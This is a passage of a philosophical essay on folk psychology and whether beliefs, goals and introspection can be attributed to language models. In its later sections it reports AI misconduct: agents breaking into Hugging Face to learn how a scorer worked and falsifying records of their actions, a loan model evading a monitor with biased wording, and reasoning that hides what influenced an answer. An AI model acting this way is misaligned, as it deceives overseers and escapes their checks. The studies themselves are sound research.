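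However, if nothing the man hoped for ever pleased him, and he was neither grieving nor ill, we would begin to doubt that he had hoped for any of it.

### Drawing conclusions

Churchland's next law is that people who believe that p, and that if p then q, also believe that q, barring confusion, distraction and so on. In 1985 Vann McGee described an apparent counterexample from the 1980 presidential election. Ronald Reagan, a Republican, was well ahead of the Democrat Jimmy Carter in the polls, and John Anderson, also a Republican, was a distant third. Well-informed people believed that a Republican would win. They also believed that if a Republican won, then if Reagan did not win, Anderson would. But they did not believe that if Reagan did not win, Anderson would, because they thought Carter had a much better chance. They were neither confused nor distracted. Philosophers still disagree about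 what the case shows about logic, but someone who understands the law can cite the case as a reason to deny that the law always holds.

Ruth Byrne (1989) told participants that a woman will study late in the library if she has an essay to write, and that she has an essay to write. Of this group, 96 percent concluded that she would study late. When another group also read that she will study late if the library stays open, only 38 percent did. The extra sentence probably reminded them that the library might be closed, so they no longer fully believed that having an essay to write was enough to keep her there. That is more plausible than supposing that the sentence made them worse at logic. This explanation saves the law by changing our account of what the participants believed.

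The Norwegian psychologist Jan Smedslund came to think that we must always explain errors in reasoning in this way. He had reported one such error in 1963, which Karl Halvor Teigen describes in the collection by Lindstad and colleagues. Smedslund gave student nurses a deck of cards, each showing whether a patient had a certain symptom and whether the patient had a certain disease. Nearly all of them said that the symptom went with the disease, although it was equally common in patients without the disease. If 40 of 60 patients with the disease have the symptom, and so do 20 of 30 patients without it, the rate is two thirds in both groups and the symptom is useless for diagnosis. Smedslund thought the nurses had attended mainly to the cards that showed both the symptom and the disease.

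He later argued that we cannot separate bad reasoning from misunderstanding. To say a nurse reasoned badly about the cards, we have to assume she understood the question. But we judge whether she understood it partly by whether she draws sensible conclusions from it. If this is right, no experiment could show that people fail to believe what plainly follows from their beliefs, because any failure would be evidence that they had understood something different.

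Smedslund's argument goes too far. We can ask the nurse to put the question in her own words, or test her with a deck of six cards. If she then compares the two rates and says "I should have looked at the other patients", she is admitting that she understood the question but got the answer wrong. Smedslund is right only about more drastic failures. If someone never drew even the most obvious conclusions from what she said, we would have no reason to think she meant what we mean by the same words, and so could not tell what she believed.

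### Doing what one thinks will work

Churchland's last law is that people do what they believe will get them what they want, if they can and no other desire or strategy interferes. Hauser (1992), in *Act, Aim, and Unscientific Explanation*, argues that we hold a principle of this kind true a priori, without resting it on evidence. He imagines a bill collector calling a man whose loan is overdue. The man could say that he forgot, or that he has no money. But he could not reasonably say that he intends to repay, knows how and is able to, and is just one of those unusual people who don't do what they intend. Hauser thinks this would be an acceptable excuse if the principle were an empirical law.

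Hauser's principle applies only to what a person aims at, all things considered. Someone may want a ride at the fair and still not want to pay for the ticket, so a want in the weaker sense need not lead to action. Like Churchland's hedge about conflicting desires, this restriction excludes cases where a competing desire prevents the action.

An a priori principle can still help people make predictions. A loan officer who checks a borrower's references and asks what the loan is for may have good reason to believe that he intends to repay. If he does not repay, she revises her opinion of him and keeps the principle. Hauser thinks the general principles of folk psychology have hardly improved because people respond to failed predictions by learning more about one another instead of correcting a law. On this view, we should expect the lack of improvement that Churchland took for a theory's stagnation,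 because folk psychology is not a theory.

The bill collector's side of the conversation is less convincing. It does sound wrong for the man to say "I intend to repay but I won't". But the loan officer could say "He intends to repay but he won't" about someone she knows to be weak-willed, and a year later he could say "I intended to repay but I didn't". The sentence sounds odd only when he says it about himself in the present tense, as with Moore's "It's raining, but I don't believe it". This is probably because he is making a commitment and taking it back, rather than because an intention must lead to action.

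Hauser also considers a man who sets out with the money but spends it at a tavern on the way. Hauser thinks the man stopped intending to repay on time at some point between seeing the tavern and spending the last of the money. This may be true, but the main reason to believe it is that the man did not repay.

Psychologists treat such cases differently. Thomas Webb and Paschal Sheeran (2006) combined 47 experimental tests in which researchers strengthened people's intentions to do something, then measured whether they did it. Compared with those of a control group, intentions rose by an average of 0.66 standard deviations, but behavior changed by only 0.36. Psychologists usually conclude that people often fail to carry out their intentions, and look for the causes in habit, forgetting and temptation. Hauser could reply that a questionnaire answer is poor evidence of what someone aims at all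 things considered. But if he would give this reply however carefully researchers measured intentions, he is using "intend" more strictly than they are. In their sense, the law is empirical and has many exceptions.

### Smedslund's psychologic

Smedslund made the most ambitious case that psychological generalizations are true by meaning. His *What is psychologic?* describes a system of definitions and axioms meant to capture the psychology already present in everyday language. By deriving theorems from them, a psychologist can find out which statements follow from the meanings of words and which ones he has to test. Smedslund called research pseudo-empirical if it uses observation to test a statement that follows from the meanings of words. He counted it as a conceptual truth, for example, that people are surprised if and only if they experience something unexpected. A psychologist who gave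 volunteers unexpected gifts and measured their surprise might learn whether his measure was any good, but he could not discover that the statement was false.

In 1978 Smedslund applied this criticism to Albert Bandura's theory of self-efficacy, which concerns how people's confidence in their ability to do something affects what they do. He argued that its main hypotheses were necessarily true, while Bandura insisted that they were empirical. In his 2020 contribution to *Respect for Thought*, Smedslund still thought the main hypotheses were necessary, but he accepted that the theory's concrete predictions are empirical because they rely on further assumptions, such as that a certain questionnaire measures confidence. This concession makes it harder to distinguish Bandura's theory from physics, where scientists also need extra assumptions to derive predictions from basic principles.

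Smedslund's followers have looked for evidence in psychologists' own data. Arnulf, Larsen and colleagues (2014), in *Predicting Survey Responses*, used computer programs to estimate how similar in meaning the questions in several surveys were. One program was trained on news and business texts to identify which words occur in similar contexts. Such programs can rate "doctors operate on patients" as close in meaning to "physicians do surgery", although the two share no words. The researchers compared these estimates with the correlations between people's answers. In surveys about leadership and motivation at work, similarity of meaning accounted for 60 to 86 percent of the variation in the pattern of answers, but it accounted for much less on a personality test.

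Smedslund, Arnulf and Smedslund (2022), in *Is psychological science progressing?*, examined 1,565 articles that reported how much of the variation in one variable was explained by others. The average was 42.8 percent, and it had not risen since 1956. They suggest that researchers avoid hypotheses that are obviously true by meaning and hypotheses that connect unrelated things, and so test hypotheses that connect concepts with partly overlapping meanings. Their search covered only articles whose abstracts mentioned explained variance, and the most common topics were the validity and construction of tests. The result may therefore apply more to questionnaire research than to psychology as a whole.

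More recent work confirms that the wording of questions is a good guide to how people's answers correlate. *semanticfa* (2026) reports that Hommel and Arslan trained a language model to predict these correlations. On new questions, its predictions correlated at 0.59 with the observed correlations for pairs of questions and at 0.84 with those for whole scales.

But predicting answers from wording does not show that anything is analytic. Arnulf and colleagues use the statements "I like to work here" and "I do not want to quit this job". A woman could understand both but agree with only the first, because her husband has found work in another city. The statements go together because people who like their jobs usually want to keep them, which is a fact about people. Newspaper writers know this fact, so a program that learns from newspapers can pick it up along with the meanings of the words.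 According to *Culture Blind Leadership Research*, the method predicts which answers go together but not how high people score, so it could not reveal how many people like their jobs. *When Respondents Are Scarce* (2026) adds that two questions can seem similar only because of their wording, and that researchers still need people's answers to find out how the questions work.

The psychologist Henderikus Stam objects that Smedslund draws too sharp a line between conceptual and empirical statements. Quine had argued that we test statements together, so we cannot sort them individually into those that depend on meaning and those that depend on the world. Smedslund answered in 1991 that what counts as a priori depends on which axioms and definitions one chooses, which Stam considers circular. In 2002 Smedslund proposed asking native speakers whether they agree. Stam replies that such agreement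 can change, as it has for the word "gay".

McEachrane gives an example in which a fact about the world may have become part of a word's meaning. People with low self-esteem are more prone to depression. This partly follows from what clinicians mean by "depression", because they count feelings of worthlessness among its symptoms. But they may have included those feelings because they found them common in people with a persistently low mood.

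### Principles that fix meaning and can still change

If observation can put a principle into the meaning of a word, further observation might take it out again. Hilary Putnam described such a case in "The Analytic and the Synthetic" (1962). Before Einstein, physicists used this formula as if it were the definition of kinetic energy, the energy a body has because it is moving:

E = ½mv²

Here m is the body's mass and v its speed. Anyone who denied the formula would have seemed not to understand the term, and if a measurement had disagreed with it, physicists would have blamed the measurement. Einstein's theory of relativity replaced it with

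E = mc² × [1/√(1 − v²/c²) − 1],

where c is the speed of light. For a moving car the two formulas give almost exactly the same result. For a particle at 60 percent of the speed of light, the old formula gives 0.18mc² and the new one gives 0.25mc². Physicists gave up the old formula, but they did not conclude that there was no such thing as kinetic energy.

Putnam explained this by calling energy a law-cluster concept. Energy appears in many laws, which together give the concept its identity, so physicists can give up one and still be talking about energy. By contrast, being an unmarried man is the only thing that makes someone a bachelor, and there are no important laws about bachelors that could preserve the word's meaning if we dropped that condition.

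Sellars had reached a similar view in "Concepts as Involving Laws and Inconceivable without Them" (1948). He thought the laws we accept about a kind of thing are part of our concept of it. Someone who understands "copper", for example, is ready to infer that a copper wire will conduct electricity. Sellars held that a person who gives up such a law exchanges one concept for another, but that experience can provide good reasons for doing so. Putnam would say that Einstein discovered something new about kinetic energy, whereas Sellars could say that Einstein replaced the concept with a better one that plays a similar role.

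Churchland claims that the laws of folk psychology give "belief" and "desire" their meaning, and that these laws are not analytic. These claims would conflict if a principle that helps fix a word's meaning could never be false, but the example of kinetic energy shows that such a principle can be false. Churchland can therefore accept that denying the law of action sounds like a misunderstanding, and still say that a better theory could lead us to deny it.

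Putnam's example also implies that the law of action is harder to overthrow than Churchland suggests. No single experiment could have refuted the old formula for kinetic energy, and physicists abandoned it only when they had a rival theory. Cases of people failing to act on their desires will not refute the law of action either. To overthrow the law, we would need a theory that predicted what people do at least as well without it, and Churchland had none in 1981.

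### What could refute folk psychology

Folk psychology could be false even if all its laws were analytic. Horgan and Woodward (1985), in *Folk Psychology is Here to Stay*, divide folk psychology into a set of principles and the claim that people generally have the beliefs and desires we attribute to them. The principles only describe what happens if someone has certain attitudes, so they would be true even if nobody had any, just as it is true that every unicorn has a horn. Lewis separated an analytic conditional from an empirical Ramsey sentence for much the same reason. Churchland's three grounds for suspicion mainly target the claim that there are beliefs, which the analyticity of the laws would not protect.

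Horgan and Woodward answer the complaint that folk psychology does not explain sleep or vision by pointing out that people are often wrong about what a theory ought to explain. Eighteenth-century chemists expected one theory to explain both how metals form compounds and why they are shiny, and some criticized Lavoisier's theory for not explaining the shininess. Horgan and Woodward also doubt that folk psychology has stagnated, since people now appeal more readily to unconscious motives and to the situation someone is in. Even if folk psychology had changed slowly, that would be little evidence against it. People have judged for thousands of years that a camel died from lack of water, and nobody thinks this judgment is suspect because it belongs to no progressive theory.

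Horgan and Woodward answer the third ground, the poor fit with neuroscience, by appealing to Davidson's anomalous monism, which allows a particular belief to be an event in the brain even if neuroscientists find no general match between beliefs and brain states. Churchland therefore cannot infer that there are no beliefs just from the lack of a match. This reply does not establish that beliefs exist, and Horgan and Woodward accept that science could prove them wrong, for instance if a radical form of Skinner's behaviorism turned out to be true.

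Hauser goes further and claims that no scientific theory could replace folk psychology, because people also use it to decide what to do and to hold one another responsible. But people use some empirical theories in these ways too. Engineers, for example, use physics to decide how to build a bridge and whom to blame when it collapses.

The four laws therefore differ in how open they are to refutation. No experiment is likely to overturn the law about fear, because we would redescribe any case that seemed to go against it. The law about hope already has counterexamples, but we could give it up without losing much. The laws about inference and action are like the old formula for kinetic energy: they help fix what we mean by believing and wanting, but a better theory could still replace them. We can keep them despite many exceptions, such as forgotten errands and nurses who misread a deck of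 cards, but we could not keep them if we discovered that what people learn and want makes no systematic difference to what they do. If players in the maze game opened the same boxes whatever the researchers had shown them and whichever gem they were after, and people behaved this way everywhere else, we would have little reason to go on saying that anyone had beliefs.

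## Whether positing beliefs and goals in language models repeats what Jones did

The animated figure in the maze game presumably had no beliefs, but language models are a harder case. They answer questions, write software and carry out long tasks, and researchers often explain this behavior by attributing beliefs and goals to them.

A language model is a program that calculates how likely each possible word is to come next in a text. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, describe how this works for the text "New Orleans is in". The model converts each word, or part of a word, into a long list of numbers. It then recalculates these lists in many stages, called layers, and at each stage information passes from earlier words to later ones. It calculates the probabilities from the last word's final list, and "Louisiana" should be much more likely than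 "banana". To write a longer text, the program adds a likely word and repeats the calculation. Developers train a model by adjusting its internal settings, first so that it predicts existing text better and then so that it gives answers people rate highly. Many recent models also write out intermediate steps before they answer, which researchers call a chain of thought, though "written reasoning" is a more neutral name.

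### The two cases side by side

Jones could observe only what his neighbors said and did. Researchers can observe the text a model produces and, if it can run programs or use websites, what it does with them. They can also read every number inside the model, although the numbers are not labeled with what they represent.

Jones wanted to explain why people kept acting intelligently when they were silent. A similar question arises when language models give good answers without writing any steps. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, describes a 2023 experiment in which Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network on the board game Othello. Given only a list of the moves so far, the network could continue the game, so something in it seemed to keep track of the pieces. The researchers supposed that it had internal states representing the board, such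 as a state for a black piece on square e4.

Chalmers wants to explain AI systems by their propositional attitudes, including their goals, a project he calls "propositional interpretability". He argues that knowing which concepts are active in a system is not enough. If the concepts of killing and of humans are both active, the system might be representing an instruction to kill humans or an instruction not to. It also matters whether a system believes that a war has broken out or has a war as its goal. His long-term aim is a "thought log" that lists a system's attitudes as they change. For a chess program, the log might record the goal of winning, then a judgment with 80 percent confidence that a certain queen move will win, and then the goal of making that move.

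Jones modeled thoughts on speech. Researchers who posit beliefs in a language model start from his finished theory and model the states they posit on human beliefs and desires. Like Jones, Chalmers adds a commentary that qualifies the comparison. The attitudes he has in mind need not be conscious or belong to a mind, and some may have contents more like maps than sentences. In this broad sense, even a thermostat represents the temperature as 60 degrees and has the goal of making it 70. Researchers may eventually replace "belief" and "desire" with more exact categories.

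This commentary removes much more from the model than Jones's did. Jones removed the sound and the moving tongue but kept the idea that thoughts produce intelligent behavior of every kind. If a thermostat has goals, we learn little from being told that a language model has goals, unless we also learn which goals it has and how they combine with what it represents as true.

### What written reasoning leaves out

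A language model's written reasoning resembles thinking-out-loud, the candid speech that Sellars took as Jones's model for thought. But in Jones's theory the hungry man's announcement did not cause him to eat, whereas a language model calculates each new word from all the words before it, including its own. If it writes that a flight leaves at nine and that the drive takes an hour, those sentences can cause it to recommend a taxi at seven. An ancestor with no concept of a thought could explain the recommendation by pointing to the earlier sentences. He would need to posit something hidden only where what the model has written doesn't explain its behavior.

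Yanda Chen and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic (2025) found many such cases in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thought the answer was A. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had evidently influenced it, and the researchers checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned it in 25 percent of these cases, and DeepSeek R1's in 39 percent. The figures may be different for the much more capable models that companies have released since.

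The shoppers who chose the stockings on the right did not mention position either. But the shoppers explained their choice afterward, whereas the models wrote their reasoning before answering, when it could still affect the answer. The experiment shows that written reasoning often omits something that influenced the answer, but the reasoning itself may also have affected the answer. A model can probably copy an answer from a hint without writing any steps, but it probably can't work out a complicated plan that way. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, point out that models at the time were much less capable when they could not write out their reasoning. They expect this to change as models become able to do more between one word and the next, and some future models may not reason in ordinary language at all.

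### When an inner state counts as a belief

Jones's thoughts count as thoughts because of the role they play. Herrmann and Levinstein try to say what role an internal state of a language model must play to count as a belief. They look inside the model because it is hard to measure a model's beliefs by offering it bets. It cannot receive the winnings, and it is not clear that it would care about money if it could. They set four conditions:

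- **Accuracy.** The state should usually match the truth on questions where we would expect the model to know the answer.
- **Coherence.** If the state marks "Paris is in France" as true, it should mark the denial as false. It should also cover combinations of sentences and stay the same when someone rewords them.
- **Uniformity.** The same method of reading the state should work for different subjects, such as cities and numbers.
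- **Use.** The model should rely on the state, as people rely on beliefs, in working out what to write.

A state can meet each condition to a greater or lesser degree. Accuracy, coherence and use correspond roughly to Sellars's three kinds of move, from the world to words, from words to other words, and from words to action. Uniformity has no counterpart in his account. Herrmann and Levinstein include it mainly for practical reasons, because researchers could not reliably read a state that recorded truth differently for every topic. They allow that a model that recorded truth this way would still have beliefs in some sense.

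To test whether a model uses an internal state as a belief, they imagine a model that reads that it is raining and that it can bring an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. It recommends the umbrella. Researchers then alter its internal state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" as if the sentence were false. If the model now recommends the newspaper, this is some evidence that it was using the state as a belief.

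### Reading, changing and implanting beliefs

To look for such states, researchers often train a probe, a separate program designed to extract a particular piece of information from a model's internal numbers. In 2023 Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell built probes that distinguished true statements from false ones with high accuracy, but their statements contained no negations. When Herrmann and Levinstein tested the method on statements such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on common facts fell from over 80 percent to between 40 and 60 percent, about the same as guessing, even when the probes had some training on other negated sentences. The probes had apparently detected something that accompanied truth in the original statements but was not truth itself.

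Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) reported better results in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, with a probe meant to tell deceptive responses from honest ones. When set to wrongly flag only 1 percent of ordinary responses, it caught 95 to 99 percent of the deceptive responses in their tests. In one test, the model plays a trading bot that acts on an illegal tip and then lies to its boss. Smith and colleagues, one of whom had helped build the probe, later questioned whether this counts as deception. The model may have taken the scenario as an instruction to play a dishonest character, in which case it was not trying to fool anyone. If so, the probe matched the researchers' labels without detecting an intention to deceive.

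Researchers have stronger evidence when they change a state and the behavior changes to match. In the Othello experiment, they altered the state for a black piece on e4 so that it represented a white one, and the network then made moves that suited the altered board. This showed that the state was guiding the network's play, whereas a probe alone might pick up a state that merely accompanies the position of the pieces.

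In a less tidy result from 2022 that Chalmers describes, Kevin Meng and colleagues changed a language model so that its output placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The model also produced advice to fly to Rome to see the tower, as someone with that belief would. But when the text began "Rome has a tower called", the model did not continue with "the Eiffel Tower". The change produced something that played part of the role of a belief but lacked the coherence we expect of one.

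Another method is to train a model on many documents that treat a false claim as true. According to Smith and colleagues, a 2025 study by Stewart Slocum and colleagues found that this only sometimes implants the belief, and that it works less well for implausible claims. To find out whether it has worked, researchers have to test for the belief as they would for any other. The method is therefore useful for producing cases to study, but it cannot establish that models have beliefs.

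In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mantas Mazeika and colleagues looked for preferences in language models by asking them to choose between many pairs of outcomes and trying to fit the choices to a utility scale. The choices of more capable models fitted such a scale better and were less often circular (preferring A to B, B to C and C to A). This is evidence that the answers were not just random. But a woman who says she would rather carry an umbrella can also pick one up, whereas the models in these tests only gave answers. Further evidence is needed to show that the same preferences guide what models do when they can act.

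### Playing a part or changing one's mind

A model's apparent beliefs also depend heavily on its prompt. Smith and colleagues examined a test of honesty called MASK, in which one prompt casts the model as a secret service agent guarding classified documents. The prompt implies a breach, and then the President asks whether everything is secure. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro assured him that it was, but also described its own rigid posture and steady gaze, as a novelist might. When asked to stop role-playing after prompts from this test, the model almost always identified itself as Gemini again. When the researchers asked what the prompt writer's job probably was, it often guessed AI safety researcher.

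They got a different result by telling Gemini that it was Qwen, a model made by another company. Gemini kept claiming to be Qwen under ordinary questioning, and usually stopped only when they gave it convincing evidence or used tricks designed to override its instructions. Telling it to pretend to be Qwen did not have this effect. The researchers concluded that telling Gemini it was Qwen had probably changed what it believed about itself, so its false answers were honest mistakes.

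That conclusion is reasonable, but few people would change their minds about who they are because of one sentence. A standard language model starts each conversation with no memory of earlier ones, so it may be better to attribute such a belief to the model in a particular conversation than to the model in general. Jones did not need this distinction, because his neighbors kept most of their beliefs from one conversation to the next.

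### The motive for a break-in

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The agents were language models that could run programs and take other actions over a long task. They had to solve hacking problems, and an automated scorer would judge their results. According to The Decoder, OpenAI first reported that the agents had broken in to steal the solutions.

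Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) then investigated the agents' behavior for METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, they concluded that the main motive seemed to be finding out how the scorer worked. Many agents were already confident that their problems were impossible, so they had little use for legitimate solutions. They also believed that the scorer would check how they had obtained their results. As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI had not set up any such check, but the belief still helps to explain the break-in.

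This explanation has the same form as one of Jones's. The investigators attributed a goal and a belief that together explained what the agents did, and preferred this pair to another that fit less well. But they could also read the agents' written reasoning, so they did not have to guess the motive from behavior alone. In a summary of the work, Greenblatt (2026) says that agents most often said they joined the attack to learn how the scorer worked so they could trick it. Others wanted solutions to particular problems, or passwords and equipment they could share.

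There is some reason to think the agents' reasoning was candid. They worked hard to falsify the records of their actions but did not seem to try to disguise their reasoning, so they were probably not writing it to mislead a reader. But the investigators had to rely on often unreliable AI systems to sort through more than a thousand very long records, and the experiment with hints shows that a model's reasoning can leave out something that influenced the model. A more direct test would be to tell similar agents, in a sealed simulation, exactly how the scorer works. If they no longer tried to break in, we would have better evidence that the original agents' motive was to find this out.

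### A theory the models have read

Jones's neighbors had no words for thoughts when he proposed his theory, so they could not have learned from it to talk as if it were true. Language models, however, learn from text by people who already explain one another's behavior by beliefs and desires. A model that writes "I want to finish this task" may do so only because people write such things in similar contexts. It can also learn longer patterns from stories in which characters form plans, hide them and act on them. Folk psychology might therefore predict a model's output well because the output imitates people, not because the model has states like theirs.

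Imitation may itself require inner states. To continue a story about a woman looking for a key, a model has to keep track of where she thinks the key is. But this represents the character's belief, and it does not follow that the model believes anything about the key. The Othello network learned from moves in a game, not from anything people had said about minds, so its states for the pieces cannot be copied from folk psychology. These states, however, resemble only a small part of what we call belief, since they represent only the board.

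Researchers have an advantage over Jones because they can inspect the mechanism. In 1974 David Lewis imagined that we knew every physical fact about a man called Karl and had to work out what he believed, wanted and meant. Lewis did not think anyone could do this in practice. Chalmers argues that the task is closer to practical for AI systems, because we can know almost everything about the calculations they perform and can rerun them under different conditions. A researcher who posits a belief in a language model can immediately start looking for the state that plays its role, whereas Jones had no idea how thoughts would fit into the rest of science.

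She can see all the numbers and still not know which ones to look for. To train a probe for truth, she needs statements she already knows to be true or false. To find a goal, she needs some idea of what the model would do if it had that goal. She still relies on the old theory to interpret the mechanism, at least until she has a better one.

### A stance, a real state or a mistake

Smith and colleagues follow the philosopher Daniel Dennett in holding that a system has a belief to the extent that we can predict what it does by treating it as a rational agent with that belief. They do not require the belief to be a separate state inside the model. Dennett called treating a system as a rational agent the intentional stance. Programmers take this stance when they say that a model thinks they are using a different software tool, correct the misunderstanding and get better code.

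Beliefs predict actions only in combination with desires. We can often work out what an animal believes from what it does, because we can assume it wants to eat, mate and avoid being eaten. We know much less about what a language model wants, if it wants anything, so several combinations of beliefs and goals may predict its behavior equally well. Smith and colleagues accept that there may then be no fact about which combination is correct.

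Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *AI Wellbeing*, argue that some AI agents have beliefs and desires both on this view and on the view that beliefs are dispositions. They discuss agents in a simulated town, Smallville, each of which combines a language model with a file of memories in ordinary English. One agent, whose goal was to hold a Valentine's Day party, invited every resident, asked what they would like to do there and used their answers in its plans. It would be hard to explain so many conversations without mentioning the party. The best candidate for one of the agent's beliefs is a sentence in its memory file, which anyone can open and read. Some philosophers think that belief also involves conscious experience, and for them such an agent might at most be a borderline case.

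Jones, though, treats thoughts as causes of behavior, not just as a convenient way of predicting it. Suppose a computer held a table with a stored reply for every possible conversation. We could predict its replies by attributing beliefs to it, but none of its internal states would play the role of those beliefs. Jones's theory would be false of the computer, even if it were useful for predicting what the computer would say. Researchers who alter a language model's internal states to see whether its behavior changes are asking whether something like Jones's theory is true of the model.

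Chalmers thinks that some attitudes of this kind are here to stay, even if "belief" and "desire" prove to be crude names for them. He accepts that an account of a system's calculations may predict its behavior better, but he thinks it would not explain why the system acted as it did. He also expects AI systems to obey some version of the principle that agents do what they believe will get them what they want, because he thinks it is part of what believing and desiring are. If he is right, and a model regularly violated this principle, we would have been wrong to attribute those beliefs and desires to it.

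In 2022 the computer scientist Murray Shanahan argued that a basic language model doesn't really know anything, because all it does is predict sequences of words. Herrmann and Levinstein reply that this confuses what developers train a system to do with how it does it. Evolution selected people for leaving descendants, but people came to track the truth about many things. A model might likewise track what is true because this helps it predict text. This is a good answer to the claim that language models could not have beliefs, but it does not show that any of them do. Herrmann and Levinstein say that if no internal state meets their conditions, it will probably not be helpful to speak of beliefs.

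Even if models have some beliefs and goals, we can also misdescribe a particular piece of behavior. Smith and colleagues discuss a model that summarizes loan applications. Its developers rewarded it for favoring applicants of certain nationalities, but a monitoring program penalized any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe the other applicants more critically, which the monitor did not catch. We might say that it wanted to conceal its bias from the monitor, or only that it had acquired a habit of using harsher words for some applicants. If it kept using them after researchers convinced it that nothing was monitoring its summaries, the habit would be enough to explain its choice of words, and we would have no reason to posit a desire to conceal anything.

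## Whether language models can report their own states

A researcher who wanted to know why the loan model described some applicants more harshly could ask it. The model might reply that it wanted to hide its bias from the monitor, but it could write this whether or not it had that desire. In the last stage of Sellars's fable, Jones trains Dick to report his own thoughts, so his neighbors can learn what he is thinking by asking him. Several research groups have tested whether people can learn about a language model's internal states by asking it.

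### What Sellars's account requires

On Sellars's account, Dick's statements about his thoughts are reports because of how he learned to make them and what causes them. For a language model to report its states in this sense, three things would have to be true:

- People have trained the model by checking its reports against other evidence, such as its behavior.
- The model makes its reports without consulting that evidence.
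- The states it reports reliably cause the reports, so it would have reported something different if it had been in a different state.

The model would also have to understand its reports. Language models do better at this than the parrot that said "red", because a model that writes "I am thinking about bread" can usually also write what follows from that claim and what would count against it.

Language models learn to write fluently about their own states from their training text, which is also the main difficulty in testing them. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, points out that this text includes many examples of people describing their own minds, so a model can learn to write like someone who introspects without introspecting. Even a true self-description may not come from introspection. A model can correctly call itself a language model because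 its developers trained it to, without examining anything inside itself. To rule out this explanation, researchers need to know what state a model is in, and it must be a state the model could not guess from what it has read.

### Reporting a learned tendency

In January 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues published an experiment in which they trained language models on examples of a certain kind of behavior, such as making risky choices (described in Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues, *Self-Interpretability*, 2025). The examples never mentioned the tendency, but the models could describe it fairly accurately when asked. Models trained to write insecure computer code also described their code as insecure.

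No text had told the models that they took risks, which rules out the simplest form of the confound. But Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) suggest in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* that the original training text may already have linked insecure code with people's admissions of writing it. Training a model to write such code could then make the admissions more likely, even if the model had no access to its own tendency to write it.

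Plunkett and colleagues made this explanation much less likely by using random preferences. They trained OpenAI's GPT-4o and a smaller version of it to choose on behalf of 100 characters. Macbeth, for example, always chose between condos. The researchers gave each character five weights, picked at random between −100 and 100, for how much five features mattered to him. He chose the option with the higher total

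w₁o₁ + w₂o₂ + w₃o₃ + w₄o₄ + w₅o₅,

where w₁ is the weight of the first feature and o₁ is the option's score on it. Suppose that two condos differ only in ceiling height, with a weight of 60, and floor area, with a weight of −40. If one scores 0.9 for height and 0.8 for area, these features contribute 54 − 32 = 22. If the other scores 0.5 and 0.1, they contribute 30 − 4 = 26, so Macbeth takes the second condo despite its lower ceilings.

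The models were trained on 50 of each character's choices but not on the weights. The researchers then used a further set of choices to estimate the weights the models had come to use. In separate conversations, they asked the models to state the weights without choosing anything, so the models could not infer them from choices made earlier in the same conversation. The stated weights correlated with the estimated ones at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for the smaller model. Before training on the choices, the same models' guesses correlated at only 0.10 and −0.01.

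The researchers then trained the models much as Jones trained Dick, using correct reports for half of the characters. On the other half, the correlations rose to 0.74 and 0.75. The highest correlation anyone has found for people reporting their own weights is about 0.80. For new characters, whose tastes the models had to supply themselves, the correlations rose from 0.46 to 0.71 and from 0.40 to 0.70. This last result is weaker evidence, because a model could use general knowledge to guess both which cereal Jean Valjean would choose and what he would care about in a cereal.

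Jones could teach Dick to give only the reasons that Jones's theory made plausible. Plunkett and colleagues avoided this problem because they had chosen the weights themselves. It is less clear that the weights behind the models' choices caused their reports. A model might learn from Macbeth's choices that he likes high ceilings, then use this knowledge both to choose for him and to describe his taste. A biographer could do the same without introspecting. Plunkett and colleagues allow that training on the choices may also have inclined the models to state the weights, and they do not claim that the models introspected.

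### Comparing a model with an outsider

If a model has special access to its own states, it should describe them better than an equally well-informed outsider can. Felix Binder and colleagues tested this in *Looking Inward* (2024) by training models to predict features of their own answers, such as the second character. Each model predicted its own answers better than another model did after training on the same facts about it. But the model could have silently worked out its answer and then picked out the second character. The models had no advantage in predicting whether a hint would sway them, which is closer to what the shoppers with the stockings failed to notice.

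Song and colleagues objected that the two models in such a comparison may differ too much. A model might predict itself best without any introspection, because no other model is as similar to it. So they compared models with near twins, such as a copy trained from a different random starting point. Using 21 openly available models, they measured how much more probability each model assigned to one sentence than to another with slightly different grammar. They also asked the models which sentence was better English. Most models answered well, but their answers matched their own probabilities only weakly, and no better than they matched the probabilities of a near twin. The result was the same when the models had to choose the next word, even after random sequences of words, where there was no right answer.

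This is good evidence that the answers did not come from special access to the probabilities. But the questions were about English, not the models. People judge whether a sentence is grammatical by looking at the sentence, and a model may similarly use what it has learned about grammar. The experiment leaves open whether a model could report a state if asked about the state itself.

In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) re-examined a study in which a model read descriptions of right and wrong actions and learned to predict a label based on its own internal activity. The labels largely followed whether the action was wrong, so the model could have predicted them by judging the action, without detecting its internal activity. When they based the labels on an arbitrary feature of the activity instead, the model did little better than always guessing the more common label.

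### Planting a concept

Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, tried to exclude such shortcuts by changing a model's internal state directly. He first published the results in October 2025. To find the pattern of activity for a word such as "bread", he recorded a model's internal numbers when someone asked it about bread and subtracted the average for other words. He then added the result to the model's activity at one layer while it answered a different question:

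h′ = h + αv

Here h is the model's ordinary activity, v is the pattern for "bread", and α is the strength of the injection. In the prompt, the researchers told the model that they might inject a thought, and asked whether it detected one and what it was about.

When a concept was injected at the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and correctly named it on about 20 percent of trials. Lindsey counted a trial as a success only if the model claimed to detect something before it wrote the word for the concept, since otherwise it could have noticed the word in its own output. In 100 trials without an injection, neither Opus 4.1 nor any other released Claude model he tested claimed to detect one. A model with a false-positive rate of 3 percent would still produce no false positives in 100 trials about 5 percent of the time.

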